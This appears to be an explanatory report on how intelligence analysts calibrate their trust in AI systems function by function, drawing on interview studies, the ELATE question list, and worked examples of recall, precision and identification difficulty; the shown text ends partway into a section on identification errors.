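# Calibrated trust in AI decision support: how intelligence analysts divide work with a system they trust for some functions and not others

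## Trusting an AI for one function and not another

Selective trust means trusting a machine for some of its functions and not for others. A function is one separable part of a job, such as noticing a radio signal or naming the ship that sent it. One signals intelligence team, which worked from intercepted transmissions, mostly left identification to its own people and used its AI system "just for detection as a tipper", as one user told interviewers. A tipper is an alert that shows an analyst where to look without identifying what is there. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) quotes the remark in a list of 53 design topics drawn from 67 incidents in which people gained or lost trust in an AI.

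### From collection to report

An intelligence analyst answers questions for someone who has to act, perhaps a ship's captain or a minister. The analyst works out what information would settle the question and submits a "collection requirement", a formal request to gather it by satellite, listening post or human source. Collectors bring back raw material, and specialists decode or translate it. The analyst then compares it with what the office already knows, decides what it means and writes the report. According to MITRE's *The Prevailing Narratives About Open Source Intelligence Are Misguided* (2023), analysts spend most of their time working out what is happening. They search familiar data for telltale behaviour and identify the people or things that show it.

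AI came into intelligence work because there was too much material to look through. Dorton and Harper (2022) note in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* that many people see AI as the way the intelligence community will cope with growing data. One user quoted by Dorton and Stanley had so much material that reviewing it by hand was impractical, and so had "nothing to lose by using the tool". Agencies have handed over, or are preparing to hand over, functions that fit this need. McMahon (2024) lists face recognition, object detection, translation and the spotting of insider threats in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. The FBI uses AI to help sort and prioritise tips from the public, and the CIA has built a chat tool to help its analysts access open-source material.

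Finding more material does not by itself produce better intelligence. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, repeats the well-known judgement that major intelligence failures usually come from errors of analysis rather than gaps in collection. A system that only detects therefore helps analysts find material but may leave them less time to analyse it, since somebody has to judge each item it flags.

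The harm from a wrong judgment varies a great deal. Dorton and Stanley interviewed eight people in what they call high-consequence work: four in defence and intelligence, three in aviation and one in health care. Their interview script includes a ten-point scale for how critical a task is. A 1 means that people have plenty of ways around a late or wrong result, or that its effect on life, safety and the mission is negligible. A 10 means that such a result would cause death or the failure of the mission. Because the scale rates individual tasks, two functions of one system can have very different scores. A false tip may waste ten minutes of an analyst's time, while a false identification that reaches a commander can lead to a strike on the wrong target.

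### Detection, classification and identification

Detection means deciding that something of possible interest is present. Classification assigns it to a general type, and identification determines the specific type, unit, person or emitter (any device that sends out a signal, such as a radar or a radio). The table follows one invented signal and one invented photograph through all three steps.

| Function | In signals | In imagery |
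|---|---|---|
| Detection | A regular pulse stands out from the background noise | An object in a clearing was not there last week |
| Classification | The pulse comes from a ship's navigation radar | The object is a tracked vehicle |
| Identification | The radar is the set aboard one particular ship | The vehicle is a particular model of tank, from a known battalion |

A system's ability to detect a radar pulse is weak evidence that it can identify the ship that sent it. The system only has to separate the pulse from noise to detect it, but identifying the ship also requires distinguishing its radar from others of the same make, using earlier recordings of that radar.

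People in the field use these words loosely. *Trustable AI*, a 2021 article on naval intelligence by Dorton and Harper, describes a signals intelligence collector who found an AI system strong as a tipper and weak "as a classifier". This may well be the same case as the one above, where the user spoke of "ID". Anyone who compares two teams' experience has to ask which decision each team means.

### Trust and reliance

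The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An analyst who can check every output without any effort runs no risk by using the system and doesn't need to trust it, but one with ten thousand intercepts to read in a single shift is vulnerable to whatever the system misses.

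Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as acting on its output without checking. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose an analyst has seen the system catch a dozen faint signals, and so comes to believe it is capable, then views it favourably, then intends to work from its alerts. The analyst may still not do so, either because there is no time to set the system up or because the effort seems greater than the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, whatever the level of trust.

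A workflow therefore doesn't directly show how much people trust a system. The signals intelligence user reported a pattern of use, which Dorton and Stanley interpret as trust gained in some functions and lost in others. That is a reasonable reading of an interview about trust, but a standing order that a person must confirm every identification would produce much the same pattern, even in a team that trusted the system completely.

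*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, distinguishes between whether a system deserves trust and whether it appears to. The two can differ in either direction because people infer a system's qualities from limited cues. Engineers can make a system reliable, but they cannot program users' impressions of it.

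### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties, and an invented case shows how they differ. Suppose that in home waters a system flags 95% of transmissions of interest (its recall) and names the emitter correctly 60% of the time. Analysts rate their trust on a scale from 0, which means assuming every output is wrong, to 10, which means assuming every output is right. Dorton and Stanley's interviewers used such a scale.

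Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is what Lee and See call distrust. An analyst who gives the whole system a trust rating of 8 shows both, because 8 is too low for detection and too high for identification. A single rating can hide these errors because it looks about right as an average.

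Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A second analyst rates their trust in detection at 8 and in identification at 7. The order is correct, but trust falls by only one point while capability falls from 95 in 100 to 60 in 100. In Lee and See's terms, the resolution is poor because a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each function according to how well it works, and low when their trust reflects the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in performance over time. If the ship sails into waters full of unfamiliar emitters and correct identifications fall to 30 in 100, an analyst with high temporal specificity trusts the identifications less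 that same day, while one with low temporal specificity adjusts only after a long run of mistakes.

Selective trust is therefore the same thing as high functional specificity, and it does not guarantee calibration. An analyst may hold separate levels of trust for detection and identification and have both wrong, for instance by rejecting every name the system offers because of one memorable mistake. ELATE gives no accuracy figures for the signals intelligence system, so whether users' selective trust in it was also calibrated remains unknown.

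Common ways of asking about trust make selective trust hard to see. In the ELATE interview script, interviewees give one number for their trust in "the AI" before the incident and one for after it, so a person who would give detection a 9 and identification a 2 has no good answer. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a British government guide, quotes a question people have asked that also has no single answer if the AI does more than one thing: "How do I know whether this AI is any good?"

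Users may also need help to develop selective trust. In research on trust between people, Lee and See found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific party. They infer that users may need separate information about each level of a machine, down to its functions and modes. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an "all-or-none" belief, held by some people, that one should abandon a machine once it makes an error. Someone with this belief who sees a wrong identification would trust the system's detection less too. The paper offers the plausible hypothesis that general beliefs about machines matter most at the start and matter less as users learn about the specific system. If so, trust would be least specific in the first weeks with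 a new system.

### Misuse and disuse

Poorly placed trust can lead to misuse or disuse, terms that Lee and See take from an earlier paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when that is unwarranted. For example, after the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew kept relying on it and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

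Either failure can affect one function alone. Dorton and Harper's naval article describes a real event from a training period off Virginia. A junior sailor on watch aboard an aircraft carrier reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the whole crew to battle stations before realising that the aircraft could not be there. The sailor did not know that the software had a setting that labelled each track (a moving contact on the display) as the most dangerous thing that nobody could yet rule out. Nothing in the account suggests that the system was wrong to show a contact, but the sailor mistook a worst-case label for an identification. It took nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust.

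Disuse is harder to establish from interviews. One intelligence user told Dorton and Stanley about a search tool that returned too many results, some of them "garbage". The user gave it up altogether. That was good judgement if the tool was poor throughout, but if it found the right reports and only ranked them badly, the user gave up a working function along with a faulty one. Someone would have had to test the two functions separately to find out.

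### Whether trust is the right concept

Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on an AI, as on a chair, but cannot trust it. In their view, trust between people depends on goodwill or on a response to commitments, and a machine has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, how people treat AI is a separate question. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon".

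Bolton raises a more practical objection in the 2022 essay *Trust Is Not a Virtue*, arguing that many people who set out to improve trust want to change something else, such as adoption, reliance or safety, and would do better to study that directly. Dorton and Stanley reply that trust is useful because it affects several of these outcomes at once, and that a tool built around reliance alone would apply less widely. They offer this as a working assumption and do not test it.

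Some of the evidence supports Bolton. Everett and colleagues report many cases in which people say they trust an AI but then do not use it, and some early findings that people use an AI they say they do not trust. In one study across several cultures, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. The Air Force paper treats trust as only one of several attitudes that lead people to use a system. A supervisor who wants to know whether analysts check the machine's identifications should watch what they do, because a trust questionnaire may not reveal it.

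Reliance alone does not show why analysts behave as they do, however, and the reason matters when something changes. Two analysts might both recheck every name the system offers, one because regulations require it and the other because the system has been wrong before. After an upgrade that makes identification much more accurate, the second may start to accept the names, while the first will go on checking until the regulations change. Before the upgrade their reliance looks identical, and only asking them about trust would reveal the difference.

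A third criticism accepts that trust matters but rejects the idea that designers can set its level. Hoffman (2024), in *Trusting as an Emergent*, contrasts lists of factors and proposals for "designing in" trust with studying trusting as something that emerges as people work with a system. Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 definition, has moved in a similar direction. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, write that the goal is to support a process of trusting, with automation that responds to the people who use it, rather than to maximise trust or "even [to] calibrate" it. The earlier account already allowed for change, under the heading of temporal specificity. The newer one adds the person's influence on the machine, and Chiou and Lee suggest that a system's ability to respond and to resolve conflicting goals may come to matter more for design than its reliability.

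## How intelligence teams changed their work after gaining or losing trust

Much of the published evidence on how intelligence staff come to trust or distrust an AI comes from one set of interviews. Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper, then at the defence research company Sonalysts, asked people with experience of intelligence work to describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI. The interviews produced 30 incidents from 29 people, one of whom described two (Dorton, 2022, *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*). Between them, the participants had worked in many parts of the US military and intelligence community.

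Some of these events changed how a team worked. For example, signals intelligence users kept their system for detection but did the identification themselves. Other users began checking their system's data or testing its behaviour, and some used it less or stopped using it.

### The critical incident technique

Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, a way of studying a job through particular events that went well or badly. It grew out of the US Army Air Forces' programme for selecting aircrew in the Second World War, and the psychologist John Flanagan described it in 1954. Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research*, set out his five steps, which the trust study followed in outline:

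1. Researchers state the aim of the activity and what a person doing it should accomplish. Here the activity was intelligence work with the help of an AI.
2. They decide which events count and whom to ask. Dorton and Harper counted any event, or series of events, that had changed a person's trust in an AI they worked with. They looked for people who had planned, collected or analysed intelligence, or had used it to make military decisions.
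3. They collect the incidents. Flanagan preferred expert observers who watched the work, but most researchers now rely on interviews. They stop when new participants no longer mention new kinds of incident.
4. They sort the incidents into categories. A research team marked each trust story for the presence or absence of about a dozen factors that earlier studies had linked to trust.
5. They interpret the categories and report them.

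For later interviews, Dorton and Stanley used a shortened version of their original script. Each interview covered one incident and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Interviewers first asked about training and whether the AI did a task the person used to do. The person then spent most of the interview describing the incident in response to an open-ended question. Interviewers then asked whether it was clear why the AI had acted as it did and whether the person now did anything differently at work.

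The technique can capture things that a laboratory study cannot, such as what people did with a real system on a real deployment, but it relies entirely on memory. In their own research, Butterfield and colleagues spent an average of two and a half hours on the first interview and went back to participants to confirm unclear incidents. A single 45-minute conversation allows much less checking.

Dorton and Stanley's interviewers opened by asking about an AI that people "really trust, or do not trust". That question makes people more likely to recall striking episodes than long, uneventful periods. Such interviews can show that a team divided its work in a certain way, but not how many teams do so.

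### What made people gain or lose trust

Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in gaining or losing trust across the 30 incidents in Dorton and Harper's full 2022 study. Explainability is how well a person can understand what a system is doing and why. Most incidents involved two or more factors.

An earlier article by Dorton and Harper describes nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Explainability figured in eight of them, including all five losses. Utility, meaning how useful the system was for the task, figured in three gains and three losses. Errors or false alarms figured in three of the losses and none of the gains. Reputation figured in two of the gains and none of the losses. One analyst had a little trust in a tool before using it, because the team already used it and the analyst trusted the team.

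Two stories about losing trust show what a lack of explainability meant in practice. A ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override the route a mapping tool recommended. Search and rescue planners put bad data into another mapping tool and got bad results, but did not understand the theory behind the tool well enough to find the errors. In the stories about gaining trust, analysts said they could trust a system despite its occasional errors because they knew why it made them.

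Nine stories are too few to rank the factors. Even if they had been a random sample, eight in nine would be compatible with a true frequency from about 52% to almost 100%, and six in nine with one from about 30% to 93%. The explainability category was also broad, covering understanding, explanation and feedback. The script may also have prompted people to mention explainability. Dorton and Stanley's version asks everyone whether it was clear why the AI did what it did. They made it mainly by removing questions from the original, so the earlier participants were probably asked the same question.

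In a 2023 study from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, participants said they relied more on an AI's advice when its recommendations were more explainable, but their actual reliance did not increase. Experienced professionals became more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose. Explanation may still have raised participants' trust without changing their reliance, but the result makes it risky to assume that people who say they understood a system also used it differently.

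The most useful parts of the interviews are the descriptions of how work changed. People can easily be mistaken about what influenced them, but less easily about whether their team stopped using a system's identifications.

### The signals intelligence case

The 2021 naval article and the ELATE report very probably describe the same signals intelligence system. In the article, Dorton and Harper describe one collector who understood the system's strengths and weaknesses and arranged the work to use its alerts and compensate for its poor classifications. Overall, the collector viewed the system favourably, as giving "good enough advice as a tipper that a human could have missed". The collector was judging it by what people would have overlooked without it, and by that standard a wrong label on a real signal did little harm.

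Dorton and Stanley describe how a whole team changed its workflow and its members' responsibilities to match what they trusted the AI to do. The user they quote said the team "primarily" avoided the system for identification, so the team may still have used its answers occasionally. The researchers replaced some of the user's wording with "entity", so readers cannot tell whether the team was identifying radars, ships or people.

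The 2021 publication lists the story as an example of gaining trust, while the 2024 publication uses it to illustrate a gain for some functions and a loss for others. Classifying each incident as either a gain or a loss hides mixed cases like this one, so some of the other 29 incidents may contain a similar split that the published counts do not show.

Dorton and Harper write that the adaptation was possible because the collector understood the system. Neither publication reports what caused the system's errors, but an invented example shows how such understanding could help. Suppose that a system names emitters by comparing each signal with a library of recordings, and that the library is out of date. An analyst who knows this can see that the fault affects the comparison but not the earlier step, in which the system picks a signal out of the noise, so the alerts remain usable. An analyst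 who sees only a run of wrong names cannot tell how far the fault extends, and may either check everything or abandon the system.

A team may not need to understand the algorithm to divide the work this way, though. It could simply notice that the alerts usually lead to something and the names are often wrong. Another intelligence user gained confidence because "the algorithm consistently gives results that are imperfect". Dorton and Stanley explain that this consistency helped users tell whether the system was working properly. Users may be able to plan around errors that follow a steady pattern without knowing their cause.

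It is also unclear how much work the change moved from the AI to people, because Dorton and Stanley say that responsibilities changed but do not describe the earlier arrangement or give the hours worked before and after. If the team had been using identifications made by the AI, taking that function back added to the analysts' work. If people had always made the identifications, the team lost only a reduction in work that it had hoped for. The collector was happy with the result, which is some evidence that the change worked but does not measure its effect.

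### Other adaptations and what they cost

Dorton, Harper and Kelly Neville described such changes in a short paper, *Adaptations to Trust Incidents with Artificial Intelligence*, in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 2022 proceedings. The details that follow come from Dorton and Stanley's later report, which draws on the paper for four cases, including that of the signals intelligence team.

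One team lost trust in its AI but kept using it, and began to check every input before running it. "We had to go through every line of data," one user said. Cleaning the data took a lot of effort, and the team also changed how much time it spent looking for the right data.

Another group tested the system by changing the value of one input. The user who described this test called it a checksum, after the small calculation used in computing to detect corrupted data. One reviewer came to ask for the test routinely, and analysts learned to include it in briefs they knew this person would read. This suggests that the practice depended on that reviewer and might have stopped if they had moved to another post.

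In a third case, a system ran continuously but produced output only when it found something. "We thought it was broken because it never worked," one user said. Later the users relied on it extensively, and the same user, having come to trust the indicators that it was running correctly, felt much less nervous when it found nothing. Greater trust changed how people interpreted a lack of output, which made the system useful even when it had nothing to report.

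Some people responded by using the AI less. An intelligence user who spent hours a day combing through reports used one system less often because relevant information was hard to find in it. Another stopped using a new search tool because it treated Boolean operators (AND, OR and NOT) more loosely than every system the user had worked with before.

| What people did | What changed | Likely cost in labour |
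|---|---|---|
| Took over identification and left detection to the AI | Who does the task | A person must identify each flagged item that matters |
| Checked every line of input before a run | What people check | High, and it grows with the amount of data |
| Changed one input to see how the system responded | What people check | Low, about one extra test for each brief |
| Relied on an always-on detector, even when it was silent | When they use the AI | Low once people trust the indicators |
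| Used a search system less, or stopped | When they use the AI | People must find the material some other way |

The estimates of effort are mostly inferences. The line-by-line check is the only one whose effort a user commented on, and nobody recorded the hours. If a run uses 2,000 lines of data and each takes five seconds to check, for example, the check takes about two hours and 47 minutes, and twice as long if the data doubles, whereas repeating the run with one input changed takes a second run and a few minutes to compare the results.

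Changing an input to see how the output responds is quicker than checking the data line by line, but it cannot replace that check because the two find different faults. For example, a tool might estimate how far a ship could have sailed since its last known position. An analyst doubles the ship's speed and expects the distance to double. If the distance doesn't change, the tool isn't using the speed. But if someone entered the wrong starting position, the distance will still double, and the tool will pass the test while giving the wrong search area. Checking the data line by line could catch the wrong position, but it would not reveal that the tool isn't using the speed.

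Dorton and Harper go too far in concluding that when an AI gives wrong answers, operators will still adapt their work and use it for the tasks they trust it with. Some of their own participants, and some of Dorton and Stanley's, simply stopped using a tool. Whether people adapted or stopped may depend partly on what else was available. The person who abandoned the loose search tool had used other systems that handled queries as expected. An all-source analyst, who combines material from every kind of collection, told Dorton and Harper that losing one AI tool would be "a mission failure for me". Someone in that position has good reason to work around a fault whatever they think of the system, so a workaround can be a sign of dependence as much as of well-judged trust.

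### How the incidents became a list for designers

Dorton and Stanley built ELATE to bring lessons like these to people who design AI systems. They combined eight new interviews with 29 cases from earlier publications by Dorton and his colleagues and 30 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm caused by AI systems. They searched the database for reports that mentioned trust and kept those in which they could identify who had lost trust in which system. Because of how they were selected, these 30 incidents are all failures, and most of the cases in the combined collection involve a loss of trust.

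For each incident, they asked what had affected trust, what had contributed to it, whether developers could have done anything about it, and what question would have led them to do so. They turned each lesson into an item with a short title, at least two questions and a real example. Most items have one question about the user and another about the AI. Of the 101 items, 24 came from the new interviews, 34 from the earlier publications and 43 from the database. They merged overlapping items, which left 53, and sorted these into eight groups.

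Dorton and Stanley take the large overlap as a sign that they had found most of the possible items, but the figures support this only weakly. Flanagan's test is whether new incidents still add new categories. The eight new interviews yielded 24 items, an average of three each, compared with little more than one for each earlier case, and the report does not show how many of the 24 were new. The two researchers also decided what to merge by discussion, without coding the incidents separately and comparing their results. They acknowledge this limitation and say they claim only that each item fits at least one real incident.

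The signals intelligence team is the example in item 51, "User Adaptations". The item's first question is how users might change their workflows after gaining or losing trust in the AI for certain functions. The second is "How might the AI be designed to support such adaptive workflows?" For example, a developer might let a team switch off a system's identifications but keep its alerts, so that analysts who distrust the identifications don't have to see them.

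Item 51 appears in the group on sustainment, which covers maintaining and upgrading a system after people start using it. Dorton and Stanley advise developers to start with the group on user requirements and then take the others in order of importance to the project. A team that follows this advice may not reach item 51 until it has built detection and identification as a single function that users cannot separate. Anyone commissioning a system for intelligence work would do better to raise the question at the start.

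ELATE is a list of questions, and its users must find the solutions themselves. Dorton and Stanley admit that developers can easily dismiss a question as irrelevant or answer it superficially, and that the list does not tell them what to do with a good answer. On its *ELATE* page, MITRE now offers the questions as a deck of cards for groups of four to ten developers, users and other interested people, and invites development teams to help pilot new tools.

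### Studies of the wider workplace

The interviews also led Dorton to look beyond the individual user. He went back over the 30 incidents and counted 27 instances in which other people's dealings with an AI, for example as its developers or fellow users, had affected the participant's trust in it. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later case study with submariners, extends the argument. It proposes that trust depends on every part of the work system an AI fits into, including the people, the technology, the tasks and how these affect one another.

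If they are right, the signals intelligence team divided its work in response to its circumstances as well as its software. A crew with no specialist aboard might have accepted the same system's identifications because it had no better source. The idea is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any difference between two teams could count as part of the system. Comparing several teams that use identical software would show which differences matter.

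*What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) makes a similar argument about how armed forces adopt AI. Defence organisations often take a "rationalistic" approach, which treats adoption roughly as a reasoned choice based on a tool's merits. The paper questions whether that is appropriate and favours studying adoption where people use the AI. The usual approach could miss what happened in the signals intelligence case, where the team wanted half of the system, because a trial that ended in a decision to adopt or reject it would not have recorded that preference.

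The interview studies did not measure whether a new division of work produces better intelligence, and observing analysts at work would not be enough to show it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) comes closer, though it studied a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The researchers introduced an AI assistant called the Companion and compared interviews with the centre's case records, known as tickets. One analyst said that the assistant took over "boring procedural tasks" and left more time for analysis. When it was offline, three analysts asked when it would be back. The researchers also found in the tickets that analysts had come to expect its help with routine sorting of cases. However, three of the analysts handled only eight tickets between them, too few to describe how they worked, and the time a case took does not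 show whether the analyst reached the right answer.

The intelligence interviews are several years old, which limits how far their findings apply to teams today. Dorton and Harper reported results as early as 2021, so the systems they describe predate the large language models that many offices now use. Some may not have used machine learning at all. Dorton and Stanley count rule-based programs as AI, and note that often neither they nor the users knew enough about a system to say what kind it was. The signals collector could learn why the system made its mistakes and plan around them. That is probably harder with a large neural network, which even its developers only partly understand, and a team using one would have to rely more on a record of which functions it performs well and which it performs badly.

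## Measuring the AI separately on detection and identification

A team can record how well its system performs each function without understanding how the system works. This takes four steps:

1. List the functions, and separate any that combine two decisions. "Finding enemy radars", for example, combines noticing a signal with deciding whose it is.
2. Choose a measure for each function that counts the errors that matter there.
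3. Test each function in the conditions of use, with the noise, weather and traffic that the team will meet.
4. Record the results for each set of conditions, including those in which performance falls.

A product may perform more functions than its name suggests. Project Maven, for example, is a US military programme that began by using AI to find objects in drone video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over much of it in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page lists five things the software does with objects: "detect, identify, characterize, extract, and attribute". A question about Maven's accuracy could therefore be at least five questions, one about each function.

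The procedure works only for questions whose answers a tester can check. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* calls these puzzles and contrasts them with mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. Whether a signal is present and which ship sent it are usually puzzles. The captain's intentions are closer to a mystery, and a tester would struggle to mark an answer about them right or wrong.

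### Recall, precision and base rates

Testers need at least two measures of detection because a system can miss items of interest or flag too many other items. Recall is the share of items of interest that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are of interest. Testers also use the false alarm rate, which is the share of items not of interest that the system flags.

Suppose a listening post collects 10,000 intercepts, 20 of which matter. A detector with 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate flags 19 of those 20 and about 200 of the other 9,980. Analysts therefore receive about 219 flagged items, of which 19 matter, so precision is about 9%.

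The system also assigns each flagged item an identity from a list of emitters of interest. If it labels 80% of the real items correctly, about 15 labels are right and 4 are wrong. It also labels another 200 or so signals of no interest, for example by identifying a fishing boat's radar as a warship's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of detection | 9,799 correct decisions out of 10,000 | 98% |
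| Recall | 19 of 20 real items flagged | 95% |
| Precision | 19 of 219 flagged items real | 9% |
| Correct labels on real items flagged | 15 of 19 | About 80% |
| Real items both flagged and correctly labelled | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Flagged items that are real and correctly labelled | 15 of 219 | 7% |

All six figures describe the same system on the same day. A supplier could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy even though an analyst who acted on the labels without checking them would be wrong more than nine times in ten. The accuracy figure is high because almost all the intercepts are uninteresting and the system correctly ignores most of them. For the same reason, a system that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

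Precision is low mainly because of the base rate, the share of items that are of interest, which here is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. If 200 of the intercepts mattered, the same detector would flag 190 real items and 196 others, and its precision would be about 49%. In a test set where half the items were real, it would flag 4,750 real items and 100 others, for a precision of 98%. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little without the base rate in the test. Recall and the false alarm rate don't depend on the base rate in this way, so a team can combine them with its own base rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect, though the estimate will be good only if the test items resembled the team's own.

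Many detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold, which the team may be able to change. Raising it might cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and recall to 80%. The system would then flag 16 real items and about 50 others. Precision would rise to about 24%, but the system would miss four real items instead of one. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed item does and how much time a wasted check takes.

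Some testers combine recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The detector in the example has an F1 score of only 0.16 out of 1, although it finds 19 of every 20 real items. A detector with the two figures reversed, 9% recall and 95% precision, would have the same score. It would send analysts almost no false alarms but miss about 18 of every 20 real items.

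Dorton and Stanley describe intelligence users who came to trust a tool despite its poor accuracy and precision, because their priority was to avoid missing a real threat. One of them, the user who had "nothing to lose", said it was "a huge positive" whenever the tool found anything. These users valued recall far more than precision, so ranking tools by F1 score might have ruled out the one they wanted.

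But the remark does not show that the tool's recall was high. Someone who cannot read the rest of the material rarely learns what the tool missed. The user might have been just as pleased with a tool that found a third of the threats, since without one they would have found almost none.

### Estimating recall in service

Precision is fairly easy to measure once a system is in use, because people look at the flagged items anyway. Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 incidents in which the town's licence-plate cameras had flagged a vehicle as stolen or used in a serious crime. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), 71% of the alerts were wrong, so precision was 29%, or about 414 correct alerts. The check did not measure recall, because it included no stolen cars that the cameras had missed.

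To estimate recall, someone has to look for real items among those the system did not flag. In the intercept example, there is one real item among about 9,780 unflagged items. An analyst who checks 500 of them at random has only about a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check nearly 4,900 to have an even chance.

Finding no real items in the 500 would not be very reassuring either. If the system had missed 57 real items, a random check of that size would still find none of them about one time in 20. With 19 found and 57 missed, recall would be 25%. The check therefore cannot comfortably distinguish a detector that finds 95% of real items from one that finds 25%.

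One remedy is to seed the stream with items whose identity the testers already know and count how many the system flags. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test the staff. For signals, a tester could take a recording of a known radar, add realistic noise and put it into the stream before the detector processes it. This report bases its case for using the method in intelligence work on calculation and the airport precedent.

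Seeding gives a useful estimate of recall with far less checking. If testers add 100 known items and the system flags 95, its recall on items of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. If they add only 20 and the system flags 19, the range is wider, from about 75% to almost 100%. Because the testers know what each item is, they can also use the same trial to measure how often the identity labels are right.

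The choice of seeds can bias the result. A team's archive may contain mainly signals that the system found, because nobody noticed the others. If testers take their seeds from this archive, they will test the system on the kinds of signal it already finds and overestimate its recall. Better seeds come from items that people found without the system's help, such as a transmission that analysts traced only after another source had revealed the ship's position. Testers should also include faint and partial signals, since almost any detector will do well on clean recordings.

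A seed can cause harm if someone mistakes it for a real signal and reports it. The testers therefore need a separate list of every seed, and someone with access to it must remove the seeds before any report leaves the office. They also need to exclude the seeds when calculating precision, because adding 100 real-looking items to a stream that contains 20 changes the base rate.

Testers should record what the system flagged separately from what people did with it. One user in Dorton and Stanley's collection could not tell whether an AI had failed to detect something or had flagged it and "a human disregarded it". If testers keep only the team's final reports, they will not be able to tell which of these happened when a seed is missing from them. This matters because retraining the detector will not help if analysts were dismissing correct alerts.

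### Why identification needs more information

The Johnson criteria, published in 1958 by the US Army scientist John Johnson, are the best-known estimates of how much more detail an imaging sensor must show for people to identify a target than to detect it. Johnson had observers view military targets through night-vision equipment. He then measured the finest pattern of dark and light bars that the equipment could show under the same conditions, and calculated how many pairs of those bars would fit across the target's smallest dimension.

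For a 50% chance of success, observers needed about one pair of bars across the target to detect it, about four to recognise its general type (which corresponds to classification here), and about 6.4 to identify it. Johnson gave these as averages over several kinds of target that varied by roughly a fifth to a quarter either way.

A digital image needs at least two pixels to show a pair of bars, one dark and one light. The criteria therefore imply about 2 pixels across the target for detection, 8 for classification and 13 for identification. For a vehicle 3.2 metres wide seen from above, each pixel can cover up to 1.6 metres of ground for detection, but only 40 centimetres for classification and 25 centimetres for identification. Identification needs the finer detail in both directions, so it takes about 41 times as many pixels as detection. The number of pixels across the vehicle also falls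 with distance, so in clear air, a camera with an even chance of detecting the vehicle at 6.4 kilometres would have an even chance of identifying it at about one kilometre.

These numbers come from people looking at images from 1950s equipment. A neural network might need more pixels or fewer, and clutter such as trees and parked cars makes every step harder, so the criteria are a poor guide to the accuracy of a particular AI. The order of difficulty is more likely to carry over, because the details that distinguish two models of tank are smaller than the tank.

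Signals, like images, tend to be harder to identify than to detect, although the Johnson criteria do not apply to signals. To identify one particular radar, a system may have to measure tiny irregularities in the timing or shape of its pulses. Noise can easily hide these, so the system tends to need a stronger or longer recording than a detector does.

An image sometimes lacks the information needed to identify an object. A sharper image might show which model a truck is, but it may not show whose truck it is or why it is there. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80% of the view of an airport passport camera, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02% of a picture from space. He wanted several sources to agree before calling an identification positive. Defense One (2025) quotes him making the same point about telling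 combatants from non-combatants: "you need to have layers".

A US raid in Syria in 2019 shows how much can depend on the difference between detection and identification. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A test of vehicle detection would count Maven's output as a success because there was a vehicle, but it would not measure whether anyone had correctly identified the people inside.

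### Errors that identification adds

An identification system can also make errors that a detector cannot, because it may have hundreds of possible answers, many of them similar, while a detector has only two. Shelby Pierson, a former director of analysis at NGA, gives the example of two Russian tanks, the T-72 and the T-90. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues that knowing an object is a tank or a truck is enough for many analytic purposes, but choosing a target may require knowing which tank it is.

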